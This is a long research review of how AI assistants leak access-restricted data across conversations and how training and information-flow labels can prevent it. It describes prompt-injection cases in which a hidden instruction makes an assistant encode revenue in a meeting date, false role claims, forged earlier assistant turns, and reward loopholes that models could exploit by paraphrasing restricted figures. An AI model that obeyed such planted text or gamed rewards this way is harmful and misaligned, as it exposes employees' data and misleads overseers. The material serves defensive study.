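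A model can leak protected data through its reasoning as well as its answer. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, between 3 and 49 per cent of complete replies contained protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. These leaks matter most if the requester can read the reasoning, which some interfaces display.

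A model can also continue its reasoning in the answer. Green and colleagues found signs of this in 5.55 per cent of outputs. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 refused to share the user's age, then went on reasoning in its answer and stated the age.

One experiment tested whether private data in the reasoning causes leaks in the answer by replacing that data with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. The share of examples without an inappropriate disclosure rose by only 3 percentage points on average, and three of the eight models showed no improvement. The models also disclosed 8 percentage points less of the data they should have shared. So most leaks in answers don't depend on the data appearing in the reasoning, probably because the model can still copy it from its original input.

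In one study, longer reasoning made answers more cautious. When three models had to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of examples without an inappropriate disclosure rose by about 10 percentage points, though private data appeared more often in the reasoning itself. Reasoning doesn't help every model. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, switching it on reduced leaks in answers from 55 to 42 per cent for Qwen3 8B but increased them from 69 to 79 per cent for Apertus 8B.

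Green and colleagues also classified a sample of leaks in answers by the model's reasoning. The most common cause, at 40 per cent, was that the model misjudged the task or situation. In 16 per cent, the model itself gave the fourth explanation, arguing that the data was less sensitive than other data. A model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

Restricted data in a model's reasoning could also leak in later turns if the application keeps the reasoning in the conversation history. Otroshi Shahreza tested this by removing the target's record after the first turn, so that the protected data remained only in the earlier reasoning, and then asking for it. Olmo 3 7B Think disclosed some of it in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22. Across all seven models, this happened in 12 of 477 conversations, and the other five models accounted for only 2 of the 12.

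A model that checks a record before refusing can also reveal the answer, as query auditing theory predicts. When asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B with reasoning refused for 75 per cent of people who had one and 25 per cent of those who didn't. If half the people on file had such a diagnosis, a refusal would raise the probability that the person has one from 50 to 75 per cent.

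### Signals inside the model

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, looked for signs of an attack in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used conversations like those in Das and colleagues' audit, in which an insurer questions a hospital's assistant. Let $a_t$ be the activations after turn $t$, and $w$ a direction learned from examples that separates attacks from ordinary conversations. Their measure adds up the movement in that direction:

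$$s_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} (a_k - a_{k-1}) \cdot w = (a_t - a_0) \cdot w.$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the score depends only on where the conversation started and where it is now. In 40 conversations held back from training, the method detected every attack within three turns. With a lower threshold, it also detected two other styles of attack within five turns.

This suggests that the model often contains information about where a conversation is heading before a leak occurs. It doesn't explain the leak, because the method detects what the requester wants, whether or not the model would have disclosed it. The method may also mostly detect the topic. For single questions, Das and Fioretto built a detector that combines signals for forbidden topics, such as a patient's family history, and was up to 98 per cent accurate.

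There also seems to be no general signal for privacy violations. The directions for the insurance conversations and for a calendar assistant had almost nothing in common, and a detector trained on harmful requests in general was at most 65 per cent accurate on the insurance questions. To show that such a signal affects disclosure, researchers would have to change the activations along that direction and see whether the model leaks more or less.

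### The failure modes compared

The table also includes failures from the earlier experiments. The ratings concern whether each failure occurs and why, not how common it is in real use.

| Failure mode | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A better-worded request succeeds | Otroshi Shahreza: 4% of direct and 95% of indirect requests to Apertus 70B | Strong, but varies greatly by model |
| Earlier replies steer later ones | Liu, Jang and colleagues changed only the replies; *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* cleared the whole history | Moderate; neither tested access rules |
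| The rule fades as text piles up | *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* and *DIAL* | Weak; small models or style instructions |
| The model goes by the look of the data | Fazlija and colleagues; Maldonado Romero | Strong for which data leaks; doesn't explain a change between turns |
| Restricted data appears in the reasoning | Green and colleagues; Otroshi Shahreza | Strong for the reasoning; weak as a cause of leaks in answers |
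| Reasoning carries data into a later turn | Otroshi Shahreza: 12 of 477 conversations | Moderate; rare in most models |
| A refusal reveals the answer | Otroshi Shahreza: 75% against 25% refusals | Moderate; clearest in Qwen3 models |
| A vague reply invites more questions | Xiao and colleagues | Moderate; the simulated supervisor had instructions to ask |
| The model loses track of who is present | Ruzzetti and colleagues | Moderate; mainly in smaller models |
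| Permitted answers combine into restricted data | Arithmetic, as with the two team averages | Certain in principle |

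## Training models to keep to access rights

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse certain kinds of requests, which may be why many models guard employees' salaries more carefully than their departments, no matter who is asking. Developers can train a model further on cases where the right reply depends on the requester. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a rule called the reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

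### Learning from correct answers

In their January 2026 paper, Fazlija and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on two versions of the open model Qwen3. The versions had 8 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), compressed to four bits each. Models this small run on a single consumer graphics card, so a company can keep its records on its own machines. The training data consisted of 30,897 correct answers from models in the benchmark's first study, and three quarters of these answers included written reasoning.

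The researchers left the original parameters alone and trained a small add-on, using a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers. For a table $W$, LoRA learns two thin tables, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, and the model then uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

A table with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million numbers. With $r = 32$, as in this study, $A$ and $B$ together hold 262,000, or 1.6 per cent as many. The scaling factor $\alpha$ was also 32, so the model adds the product of $A$ and $B$ at full size. A company can switch this add-on, called an adapter, on and off.

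The table shows percentages of correct replies before and after training.

| Requests | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55.3 | 77.0 | 60.3 | 73.7 |
| Authorised | 96.0 | 97.3 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| Unauthorised | 14.5 | 56.7 | 21.9 | 50.1 |
| From supervisors | 92.4 | 88.7 | 98.8 | 84.5 |
| From requesters who lie | 0.9 | 33.9 | 4.4 | 15.3 |

The trained 8B model did better than every untrained model in the same paper, but it beat GPT-5 nano by only two points. It still failed on 43 per cent of unauthorised requests and two thirds of the lies.

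Part of the gain probably came from learning the answer format. The paper also reports the share of all replies that either disclosed restricted data or refused an authorised request, which fell from 26.9 to 16.8 per cent for the 8B model. Nearly all of these must be leaks, because the model rarely failed on authorised requests. The leak rate for unauthorised requests therefore fell by about 20 points, from about a half to about a third, while correct refusals rose by 42 points. Most of the gap between these two figures comes from the 12 per cent of the untrained model's replies that fall under none of the paper's three grades, probably because the grading program couldn't classify them. Some of those replies may also have contained restricted data.

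Both models became worse at serving supervisors. Fazlija and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off, but the 14B model now fails Alice 15 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. The models may have partly learned to give people their own data and refuse all other requests. That simpler rule would improve most of the scores in the table but lower those for supervisors.

The test used new employees and questions, but the same program generated them from the same template and with the same access rule as the training data. The results don't show whether the trained models could follow a different rule, such as one that lets everybody see departments. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reports that its trained models rejected obvious outsiders almost every time but caught subtler mismatches between role and request only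 about 70 per cent of the time.

Training also weakened some of the 8B model's general abilities. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 9.3 points, from 76.9 to 67.6 per cent. It lost up to 3.3 points on school mathematics and almost nothing on following instructions. Fazlija and colleagues suggest switching the adapter on only when the model handles protected records.

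The models were trained and tested only on single questions, so their training included no examples of refusing a second time, or of withholding from Mallory a salary they had already given Alice in the same chat.

### A secret key

An earlier scheme, *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), divided users into just two groups, those with a secret key and those without. Models were trained to release certain knowledge only when the input contained the key, a string of ten random tokens (words or word fragments). The training used pairs of answers to restricted questions, and taught the model to prefer a detailed reply when the prompt contained the key and a refusal when it didn't.

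Three Llama models trained this way made the right decision in at least 99.7 per cent of cases when the restricted subject was medicine, and in 95 to 98 per cent when it was a set of invented authors. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that answered everything would have scored 91 per cent.

The models also refused every time the researchers tried a wrong key. Liu and colleagues conclude that only an exact match works, but they tried random strings, not near misses such as a key with nine of its ten tokens correct. Guessing is a minor worry compared with a leaked key, which would give anyone who obtained it all the restricted knowledge. The key is fixed, so replacing it would mean retraining the model.

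A single key can't express a rule that lets Bob and Mallory each see only their own salary. The scheme also protects what a model learned in training, whereas an assistant normally reads salaries in its prompt. Liu and colleagues report no test over several turns, so we don't know whether knowledge that the key unlocks in one turn stays protected if the next turn doesn't include the key.

### Rewarding the right disclosures

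Supervised examples usually show one good answer to each question, although many may be acceptable. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method in most of the studies below, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. If answer $i$ gets reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

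and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model answers Mallory four times, with three refusals that score 1 and one leak that scores −1. The refusals each have an advantage of 0.58 and the leak has −1.73. If all four answers leak and score the same, the model learns nothing from them, so it has to get some answers right by chance before it can improve.

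Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to teach models which details suit a task. GPT-4 wrote about 700 cases, each with a task, some information that the task required and some that the assistant should withhold. An assistant booking a medical treatment, for example, should pass on the doctor's referral but not the patient's full insurance details. The reward is the share of required keywords in the answer minus the share of restricted ones:

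$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}.$$

Here $A$ is the set of required keywords and $D$ the set of restricted ones. An answer that contains everything scores 0, and so does one that contains nothing, so the model can't earn points by always sharing or always refusing. (An answer in the wrong format scores −1.)

All six models improved on the 73 test cases. The share of answers without any restricted information rose from 47 to 75 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 39 to 89 per cent for Mistral 7B. The researchers also tested four of the models on PrivacyLens, an existing test with human annotations. The leak rate among helpful actions was initially 39 to 52 per cent. A prompt that made the models reason about each piece of information lowered it to 32 to 47 per cent, and training lowered it further, to 29 to 34 per cent.

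Lan and colleagues did not test their models in a continuing conversation, because PrivacyLens scores only one final action. The leak rate in a conversation may well be higher. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, which describes this work and a companion study, reports substantially higher risks when static privacy tests were made dynamic.

### How a model can satisfy a reward and still leak

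Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), calls the keyword reward simple and auditable but coarse. If the restricted keyword is "60,000", an answer that says "sixty thousand" loses no points, and training could encourage that wording.

*GRASP* (2026) describes a similar problem in training models to anonymise text. If the reward only penalises correct guesses by a simulated attacker, the model can keep the revealing detail and reword it just enough that the attacker guesses wrong, even though another reader might still guess right.

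*Loyal Agents* (2026) addresses leaks by inference with a reward that subtracts a penalty for what an opponent model can work out from a reply. The opponent's randomness varies during training, which should make it harder to defeat with a single trick. Completing the task earns 1 point, and the leakage penalty has a default weight of 0.5. A reply that completes the task but leaks everything therefore scores higher (0.5) than one that leaks nothing but does none of the task (0).

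The reward in *PrivAct* (2026) better suits a company that considers any leak worse than a refusal. It gives credit for helpfulness only if nothing leaks, and it penalizes small leaks disproportionately. If $L$ is the share of sensitive items disclosed, the penalty grows with $L^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is below 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, disclosing a quarter of the items brings half the penalty of disclosing all of them.

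### Answers graded by role

*Contextual Candour* uses reinforcement learning to teach models how much detail to give each role. Its company records have eight layers, from public descriptions to board decisions. Interns may see the first layer, business analysts the first three, department managers the first six and executives all eight. The model reads the whole record and the requester's role. If an analyst asks about the last quarter, the model should describe revenue trends. An executive who asks the same question should also hear about profit targets and planned takeovers.

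One part of the reward concerns the overall level of detail. A judge model, GPT-4.1 Nano, estimates how sensitive the content of each answer is. If $M_{\text{auth}}$ is the estimated share of the answer from layers that the requester may see, and $M_{\text{unauth}}$ the share from other layers, the model earns

$$2.0\,M_{\text{auth}} - 1.2\,M_{\text{unauth}}.$$

Further reward terms penalise answers with too little detail. For instance, an answer to an executive should contain at least 12 figures. When trained without the reward for level of detail, the model gave everyone short answers of similar length, and leaks rose from 6 to 30 per cent.

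The other main part penalises specific leaks. The judge compares the answer with each fact that the requester may not see, and looks for exact copies, paraphrases and approximations. Each leak costs

$$3\,(0.85\,c + 0.15\,m),$$

where $c$ is the judge's confidence and $m$ is 1 for an exact copy, 0.9 for a paraphrase and 0.6 for an approximation. If the judge is certain, the penalties are 3.00, 2.96 and 2.82 points. "About sixty thousand" therefore costs the model almost as much as "60,000", which closes the loophole in the keyword reward. Removing this penalty raised leaks to 31 per cent.

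An answer counts as appropriate disclosure if it is correct and contains no restricted facts. Across three models and two sets of records, the trained models gave such answers in 53 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with 7 to 51 per cent for the alternatives. The table shows percentages for Qwen2.5 14B, the most successful of the three.

| Method | Company: leaks | Company: appropriate | Clinical: leaks | Clinical: appropriate |
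|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 46.5 | 48.5 | 58.1 | 35.7 |
| Separate model that allows or refuses | 61.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 37.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.7 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 40.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and policy | 34.0 | 16.8 | 52.5 | 32.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.3 | 90.3 | 9.7 | 85.9 |

This comparison of supervised and reinforcement learning is unfair because the supervised examples contained only full answers and refusals, so the model had little chance of learning to write graded answers. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, reached 79 per cent on the company records with only the policy in its prompt.

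The leak rates also count requests from people who are allowed to see everything, and answering them can't be a leak. Medical staff, who have this access, made a third of the clinical requests. After training, Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 38 per cent of all clinical cases, which implies about 58 per cent for everyone else.

GPT-4.1 Nano judged answers both in training and in the final test, so the models might have learned to score well with that judge specifically. Qwen's leak rate on the company records was similarly low (4.5 per cent) under a second judge from another company, and human checkers agreed with the original judge on leaks in 29 of 30 cases.

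*Contextual Candour* assumes that the requester's role is already verified and that the policy is fixed, so a company that changes its rules would have to retrain the model. The researchers added false claims to 100 questions from an intern, such as a claim to have just become an executive. Qwen leaked in at most 8 cases for each kind of claim, while the untrained models leaked in up to 73. In another attack, the intern's message included invented replies in which the assistant had already granted executive access. Qwen never leaked in response, but Llama and Gemma were more vulnerable. This attack is the closest the study comes to a conversation, since it did not test the models over several real turns.

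### Combining graded answers

A graded answer gives the requester partial information to use in follow-up questions, and vague answers protected information poorly against such questions in the experiments with a simulated supervisor. Two of the sample answers in *Contextual Candour* show how this could happen when access depends on the requester's role.

In one example, a member of a hospital's support staff, who is not allowed to see diagnostic or treatment information, asks about a patient's test results. The model declines to give the results but mentions that the tests were for a possible brain tumour and for monitoring phenytoin, a drug for seizures. The staff member has now learned the suspected diagnosis and part of the treatment, and can ask follow-up questions about either.

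In the other, a manager asks about a hiring plan and hears that the company is addressing discrimination complaints. Legal issues belong to a layer that managers may not see. The executive's answer mentions three complaints, and the manager could try to get that number by asking whether there was more than one.

Even answers without such slips could add up. Suppose the model may give Mallory only a rough range for Bob's salary. If it always says 55,000 to 65,000, asking again gains her nothing. But a model that makes up a new range each time might say 50,000 to 65,000, then 58,000 to 70,000, then 55,000 to 61,000. If all three are true, Bob earns between 58,000 and 61,000. After $t$ answers with ranges $I_1, \dots, I_t$, Mallory knows that his salary lies in

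$$I_1 \cap I_2 \cap \dots \cap I_t.$$

A reward that scores each answer separately doesn't prevent this. The company could fix the ranges in advance, but then ordinary software could look up the right range, and the model wouldn't need to see the salary.

Requesters can also use reinforcement learning. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, an adversary trained this way extracted the social security numbers from agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

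### Training on conversations that went wrong

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, trained and tested a defence in exchanges of several messages. They simulated an agent that holds someone's personal data and answers another agent's requests for it. In one scenario, Emily's assistant David has her meeting time and ID number. Her subordinate Mike asks for both but is allowed to know only the meeting time.

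The researchers trained a small instructor model, Qwen3 4B, but not the model that answers. The instructor reads each new message and gives the answering model advice, such as to decline a request for a credit score. The researchers first searched for attacks that worked, including false claims of urgency, authority or consent. Then they cut each failed conversation just before the advice that had not prevented the leak. From there, the instructor wrote new advice, the answering model took one more step, and the result determined the instructor's reward.

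The table shows results for 100 new scenarios. A judge read the message history to find what the agent had disclosed.

| Defence | Restricted items protected | Permitted items shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 80.7% |
| Untrained instructor | 70.0% | 81.6% |
| Trained instructor | 94.2% | 80.6% |

The researchers also searched for new attacks on the trained instructor in the 15 scenarios used for training. It still protected 79.5 per cent of restricted items, compared with 32.3 per cent for the untrained instructor under attack. With an improved privacy prompt, the protection rate fell from 89 to 55 per cent under new attacks.

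The choice of reward made a large difference. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only privacy, the agent protected 97 per cent of restricted items but shared just 48 per cent of permitted ones. They also tried a reward that combines both aims. If the agent shares $n_s$ of $N_s$ permitted items and discloses $n_u$ restricted ones, it earns

$$\frac{2n_s}{n_s + n_u + N_s}.$$

Training with this reward from the start protected only 45 per cent of restricted items, worse than no training. Wen and colleagues think the signal was too noisy early on. The formula may also be too lenient. With two permitted items and one restricted item, disclosing all three scores 0.8, while sharing one permitted item and protecting the restricted one scores 0.67. Training for privacy first and then switching to the combined reward produced the results in the table.

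This is the best evidence here that training can reduce leaks over several turns, but the trained model is an instructor that advises the model giving the answers. Each reward also covered only the next step, so training didn't directly reward the instructor for preventing harmless-looking answers from adding up to a leak. The instructor has to infer the privacy norms in each scenario, so the experiment doesn't show how well a trained model would apply a company's written access rights throughout a conversation.

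## Enforcing access rights outside the model

Training reduced leaks, but the trained models still gave some restricted data to people who weren't entitled to it. External enforcement can avoid relying on the model's judgement by keeping such data from the model.

### A rule for everyone in the conversation

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) argues that software that enforces access rights should check the rights of everyone involved in an interaction, not just the person who typed the request. One of its examples is an assistant that drafts email replies. An employee receives a message proposing a meeting, with a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and suggest the matching day of the month. When the employee asks for a draft reply, the search step finds that the revenue is $7 million, and the model proposes 7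 May. The employee sees nothing wrong with the draft and sends it, which reveals the revenue to the person who proposed the meeting.

Shared documents have the same weakness. A co-author can hide an instruction in the text. When the employee asks the assistant to improve the document, the search step draws on files that only the employee may read, and the co-author then finds information from those files in the revised version.

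Under the proposed rule, the search step may give the model a document only if everyone who will receive the output has the right to read that document. If the reply goes to two people, the software checks both of them as well as the employee. If anyone lacks that right, the software must leave the document out or get the employee's explicit consent. The employee in the example had already approved the draft, so the software would have to request consent earlier and for the specific document, for instance by asking whether the assistant may use the revenue report in a reply to this sender.

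Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft want deterministic checks because the alternatives only work some of the time. A filter on incoming text can't reliably detect a malicious request, since the employee's manager might ask for the revenue in the same words. A filter on outgoing text is unlikely to detect that a date stands for a revenue figure. Even a filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks may fail against someone who keeps trying.

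A company that fine-tunes a model on its own files has a similar problem, because the model may reproduce what it learned. Bhatt and colleagues would restrict such a model to someone who may read every document in its training data. Only Alice could then use a model trained on all three salaries. A model for the whole company could be trained only on files that everyone may read, which may leave out much of what would make it useful.

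The company therefore has to choose a set of documents and a set of people who are all allowed to read every one of them. One method is to maximise the number of person-document pairs. Ten documents that 100 people can read give 1,000 pairs, while 200 documents that eight people can read give 1,600, so the company would build the model for the eight. Finding the best choice is computationally hard, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut that starts from existing access lists. Microsoft offers a version of it in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on company data. If one of the eight later loses access to a single training document, they must also lose access to the model.

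### When people join and permissions change

In a conversation, both the audience and the access rights can change. Write $A_t$ for the people who will read the reply at turn $t$, and $R_t(x)$ for the people who may read item $x$ at that time. The software may include $x$ in the model's input only if

$$A_t \subseteq R_t(x).$$

This check must cover the conversation history as well as newly fetched records. Suppose Alice asks what Bob and Mallory earn, and the assistant answers 60,000 and 52,000. The table shows what should happen next.

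| Turn | Change | Salaries the whole audience may see | Figures to remove from the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice is alone | Alice's, Bob's and Mallory's | None |
| 2 | Bob joins | Bob's | 52,000 |
| 3 | Mallory joins | None | 52,000 and 60,000 |
| 4 | Bob and Mallory leave | Alice's, Bob's and Mallory's | None |
| 5 | Alice loses access to Bob's salary | Alice's and Mallory's | 60,000 |

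If the application checked only new searches, both figures would still be in the model's input at turn 3, when Mallory could ask for them. The chat window also has to hide the old messages from her, or she can read them without asking. At turn 4, the application can restore the figures if it has kept a full copy of the conversation and rebuilds the model's input from that copy at each turn.

The permission that Alice loses at turn 5 is harder to deal with. She already knows that Bob earns 60,000, so repeating the figure tells her little, although it now counts as a leak. Data she hasn't seen matters more. To answer her first question, the search step may have fetched Bob's whole record, including a performance rating she never asked about. If the record is still in the history, the model could reveal the rating if she asks for it after losing the right to see it.

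Deleting the record and the figure may not be enough either. Suppose the assistant also told Alice that Bob earns 8,000 more than Mallory. A search for "60,000" wouldn't find that sentence, but Mallory could add 8,000 to her own salary to work out Bob's. Restricted data can also remain in the model's earlier reasoning, as Otroshi Shahreza's test showed. Bhatt and colleagues say that security must hold when access lists change, but leave this to future work. To remove everything that depends on Bob's salary, the software has to track where each piece of text came from.

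### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control keeps track of this by attaching a label to each item and passing the label on to anything derived from it. Dorothy Denning, who also worked on trackers, published a formal model of the idea in 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to AI agents in a system called FIDES. A label there can be the set of people who may read an item. If a text $z$ draws on items $x$ and $y$, then

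$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

Alice and Bob may read Bob's salary, and Alice and Mallory may read Mallory's, so only Alice may read the sentence about the difference of 8,000 between the two salaries. The software can remove that sentence when someone else joins the conversation, without having to understand it.

A language model can mix anything in its input into its output, so in the basic version of this scheme each reply gets the combined label of everything the model read. This also stops the trick with the meeting date, because the proposed date inherits the label of the revenue figure, which the sender may not read, and the software blocks the email. Bhatt and colleagues object that hidden encodings can get around the policies of CaMeL, another 2025 design, which fixes the agent's steps in advance so that retrieved text can't change them. The objection is weaker against labels that cover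 everything the model has read, because these labels don't depend on what the reply looks like.

FIDES normally checks labels only before the agent takes an action, such as sending an email, and treats a reply to the user as harmless. In a company assistant, a reply can reveal data the user has no right to see, so the labels must be checked before replying too. Costa and colleagues say their design allows this. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, checks each item before displaying it.

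Labels also have to persist after the conversation ends. If the assistant saves a summary of Bob's performance review on Monday and reads the file on Friday, it should still treat the text as restricted. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool for agents, stores a label with each file, so that a later command that reads the file inherits the label. However, if the label lists Alice and Bob as permitted readers, it will still list Alice after she loses access. It would be safer for the label to identify the source records, so that the software can look up their current readers at every turn.

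The guarantee in FIDES covers direct copying, but not everything people can infer from an agent's actions. If the agent books a meeting with the legal department only for employees who have had a formal warning, anyone who sees the calendar learns about the warning. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee impractical because it would essentially stop the agent from doing anything visible after reading confidential data.

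### How labels pile up

As a conversation grows, its label can only become more restrictive:

$$L_n = R(x_1) \cap R(x_2) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n).$$

Suppose Alice asks about the office's opening hours, then Bob's salary, then Mallory's. The set of permitted readers shrinks from everyone to Alice and Bob, and then to Alice alone. If she now asks the assistant to post the opening hours in the team channel, the software blocks the message, although it contains nothing about salaries.

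This can happen quickly even with documents that most people are allowed to read. If 90 per cent of staff can access each document, and the permissions are independent, only 12 per cent are allowed to read a text based on 20 documents. Real access lists overlap more, so the decline would usually be slower.

Security researchers call the problem label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label tracking through language models as unsolved, because software currently has to treat every input as having affected the output. *APPA* (2026) combines readers in the same way but keeps a separate label for each run of an agent, which limits how far a restriction spreads.

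FIDES limits the problem by hiding restricted data from the model that plans the agent's steps. It stores the data in a variable, which the model can pass on by name without reading the contents. Alice could have the agent send Bob his salary statement this way without changing the conversation's label. If the agent needs information about the contents, a second, isolated model can provide it in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A company can choose to treat such answers more leniently because they carry little information.

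Restricting answers to yes or no works well against malicious instructions, since an attacker can't fit much of a command into either answer. It is riskier for secrets, since a requester can find Bob's salary with a few yes-or-no questions. A company that allows such questions would have to limit how many each requester can ask.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a test in which retrieved text contains malicious instructions. Under those policies, it also completed 8 per cent more tasks with GPT-4o than a basic agent did. This is good evidence that labels can stop such attacks without making an agent useless, but AgentDojo doesn't include requesters with different access rights.

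### Dropping labels that don't matter

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, try to keep only the labels of documents that influenced the answer. Their system first writes an answer $y$ from all the documents $C$. It then looks for a subset $S$ with a less restrictive label from which the model would have been almost as likely to write the same answer:

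$$U(y \mid C) - U(y \mid S) \leq \lambda.$$

Here $U$ measures how well the model predicts $y$ from the documents, and $\lambda$ is the loss that the company accepts. Finally, the model writes a new answer from $S$ alone, and the requester sees only this new answer.

The last step makes the method safe because the model writes the final answer without the excluded documents, so it can't copy from them even if the system misjudges which documents mattered. The choice of $S$ still depends on the first answer, so it could reveal a little, much as a refusal can.

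In a small test with an agent, the method found a less restrictive label in 17 of the 20 conversations where one was possible with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and in 19 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Asking the models which documents they had used worked in only 9 and 16, respectively. On a larger set of questions about news articles, the method found the better label in 57 per cent of possible cases with the smaller model and 39 per cent with the larger. The labels in both tests marked whether a source was trustworthy, not who could read it, but the method works the same way for both kinds of label. Its main drawback is that it needs extra calls to the model, and in the worst case the number of calls can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

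Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the search is unnecessary if the software already knows what label the answer needs. The software can then fetch only documents that meet that requirement, as Bhatt and colleagues propose. The search is more useful if the audience grows later, for instance when Alice forwards an answer or Mallory joins her chat.

### A record of what each person has learned

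Labels don't prevent a user from combining permitted answers to work out restricted information. In the earlier example of a team of five, Mallory may see the team's average pay and the average without Bob. If everyone in the company may read both averages, anything derived from them gets the label "everyone", including Bob's exact salary. This labelling is safe only if a combination is no more sensitive than its most restricted part, but Bob's salary is more sensitive than either average.

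To catch this, the software needs a record of what it has disclosed to each requester across all their chats. If Mallory has already received the average for all five, the software can refuse her the average for four of them, as in query auditing. Costa and colleagues' system would be a natural place to add this, since they say its policies could depend on the whole sequence of past messages and actions.

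The record would also help when permissions change. If Alice stops supervising Bob, the company could check which of his data she has already received.

It's less clear what the software should record. A reply in ordinary prose may disclose a salary without stating it, so the safest method is to record everything the model read when it wrote the reply. But then answering a question about Bob's job title could count as disclosing his whole record, and the software would soon refuse harmless questions. The software also needs to record which version of the data each entry refers to, because changes between versions can disclose information. If the average salary of a five-person team rises from 80,000 to 81,000 in a month when only Bob got a raise, anyone who sees both averages can work out that his raise was 5,000.

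The record would also be sensitive itself, because it would show what every employee had asked and whose personal data they had received.

### The case for a model that understands the rules

Fazlija and colleagues' argument about mixed documents applies to labels as well as filters. FIDES can label individual fields of structured data, but *Flowsh* gives each file a single label, so one confidential paragraph restricts the whole file. With ordinary prose, someone has to divide up the text and decide who may read each part. A company could give this job to a model. Access would then depend on a model's judgement again, but the model would decide before any requester could argue with it, and a person could check the labels.

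Filters can also make an assistant less useful, especially one that acts for a single person, because its purpose is often to share selected details from private records. Someone outside the company who asks when Alice is free normally has no access to her calendar. Read literally, Bhatt and colleagues' rule would prevent the assistant from using the calendar to propose a time unless Alice consented, and an assistant that sends emails automatically couldn't use it at all.

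The rule therefore suits an assistant that answers questions from company records much better than one that negotiates on someone's behalf. A negotiating assistant needs some judgement about what to share, which training can improve. Software can still narrow the choice, for example by giving the model Alice's free times but not what she is doing the rest of the day.

The risk that permitted answers combine to reveal restricted data is a weaker argument for relying on the model. A model might notice that Mallory's two questions single out Bob, but only if the application shows it both. Software that keeps a record of the questions and answers can do the subtraction exactly. The model may be better at spotting combinations that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a planning note that reveals a salary when read with an email. It can look for these as an extra check on data that has already passed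 the filter.

### When the search step ignores access rights

Many assistants have no such filter for personal secrets. In *PrivacyBench*, Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the search step fetches whatever looks relevant and leaves the model to decide what to reveal. They generated about 32,000 documents, including chats, emails and purchase histories, for 48 fictional people. Some documents contain secrets, such as a plan to resign, and each secret has a list of people who may know it.

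An assistant with access to one person's documents then talked for up to ten rounds with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played another person and tried to learn a secret, either by asking directly or by steering the conversation towards it. Only explicit and complete disclosure of the secret counted as a leak. The table gives the paper's averages for five models, with a standard prompt and with one that told the assistant to protect secrets.

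| Measure | Standard prompt | Privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which the assistant leaked the secret | 15.8% | 5.1% |
| Conversations in which it withheld the secret from someone entitled to it | 35.8% | 27.8% |
| Turns in which the search step fetched a secret the other party may not know | 62.8% | 62.3% |

According to the paper's summary, assistants leaked in up to 26.56 per cent of interactions, and the privacy prompt lowered this to 5.12 per cent. But the first figure is for the worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, under direct questioning, and the second is the average for all the models. Gemini's rate fell to 10.09 per cent, while Kimi K2's rate under direct questioning rose from 14.6 to 18.1 per cent. The plain average of the ten results with the privacy prompt is 6.1 per cent, not 5.12, so the paper probably gives some models more weight than others.

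The prompt reduced both leaks and over-refusal on average, which suggests that the models could identify to some extent who was entitled to a secret. They evidently also withheld many secrets that the search step had retrieved. But the search step still retrieved those secrets just as often, so their protection depended entirely on the model.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that software should filter the data before the model sees it, but they didn't test such a filter. It would be easy to build for *PrivacyBench*, where every secret comes with a list of permitted people, and for a company database with good access lists. It would be much harder to build for real private messages, because someone who tells a friend about a plan to resign doesn't write down who else may know. The experiment also has no single-turn comparison, so it doesn't show how much the ten rounds added to the risk.

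### Incidents in deployed assistants

The best-documented recent incidents involve Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an employee's emails, chats and files, and should use only what that employee is allowed to see.

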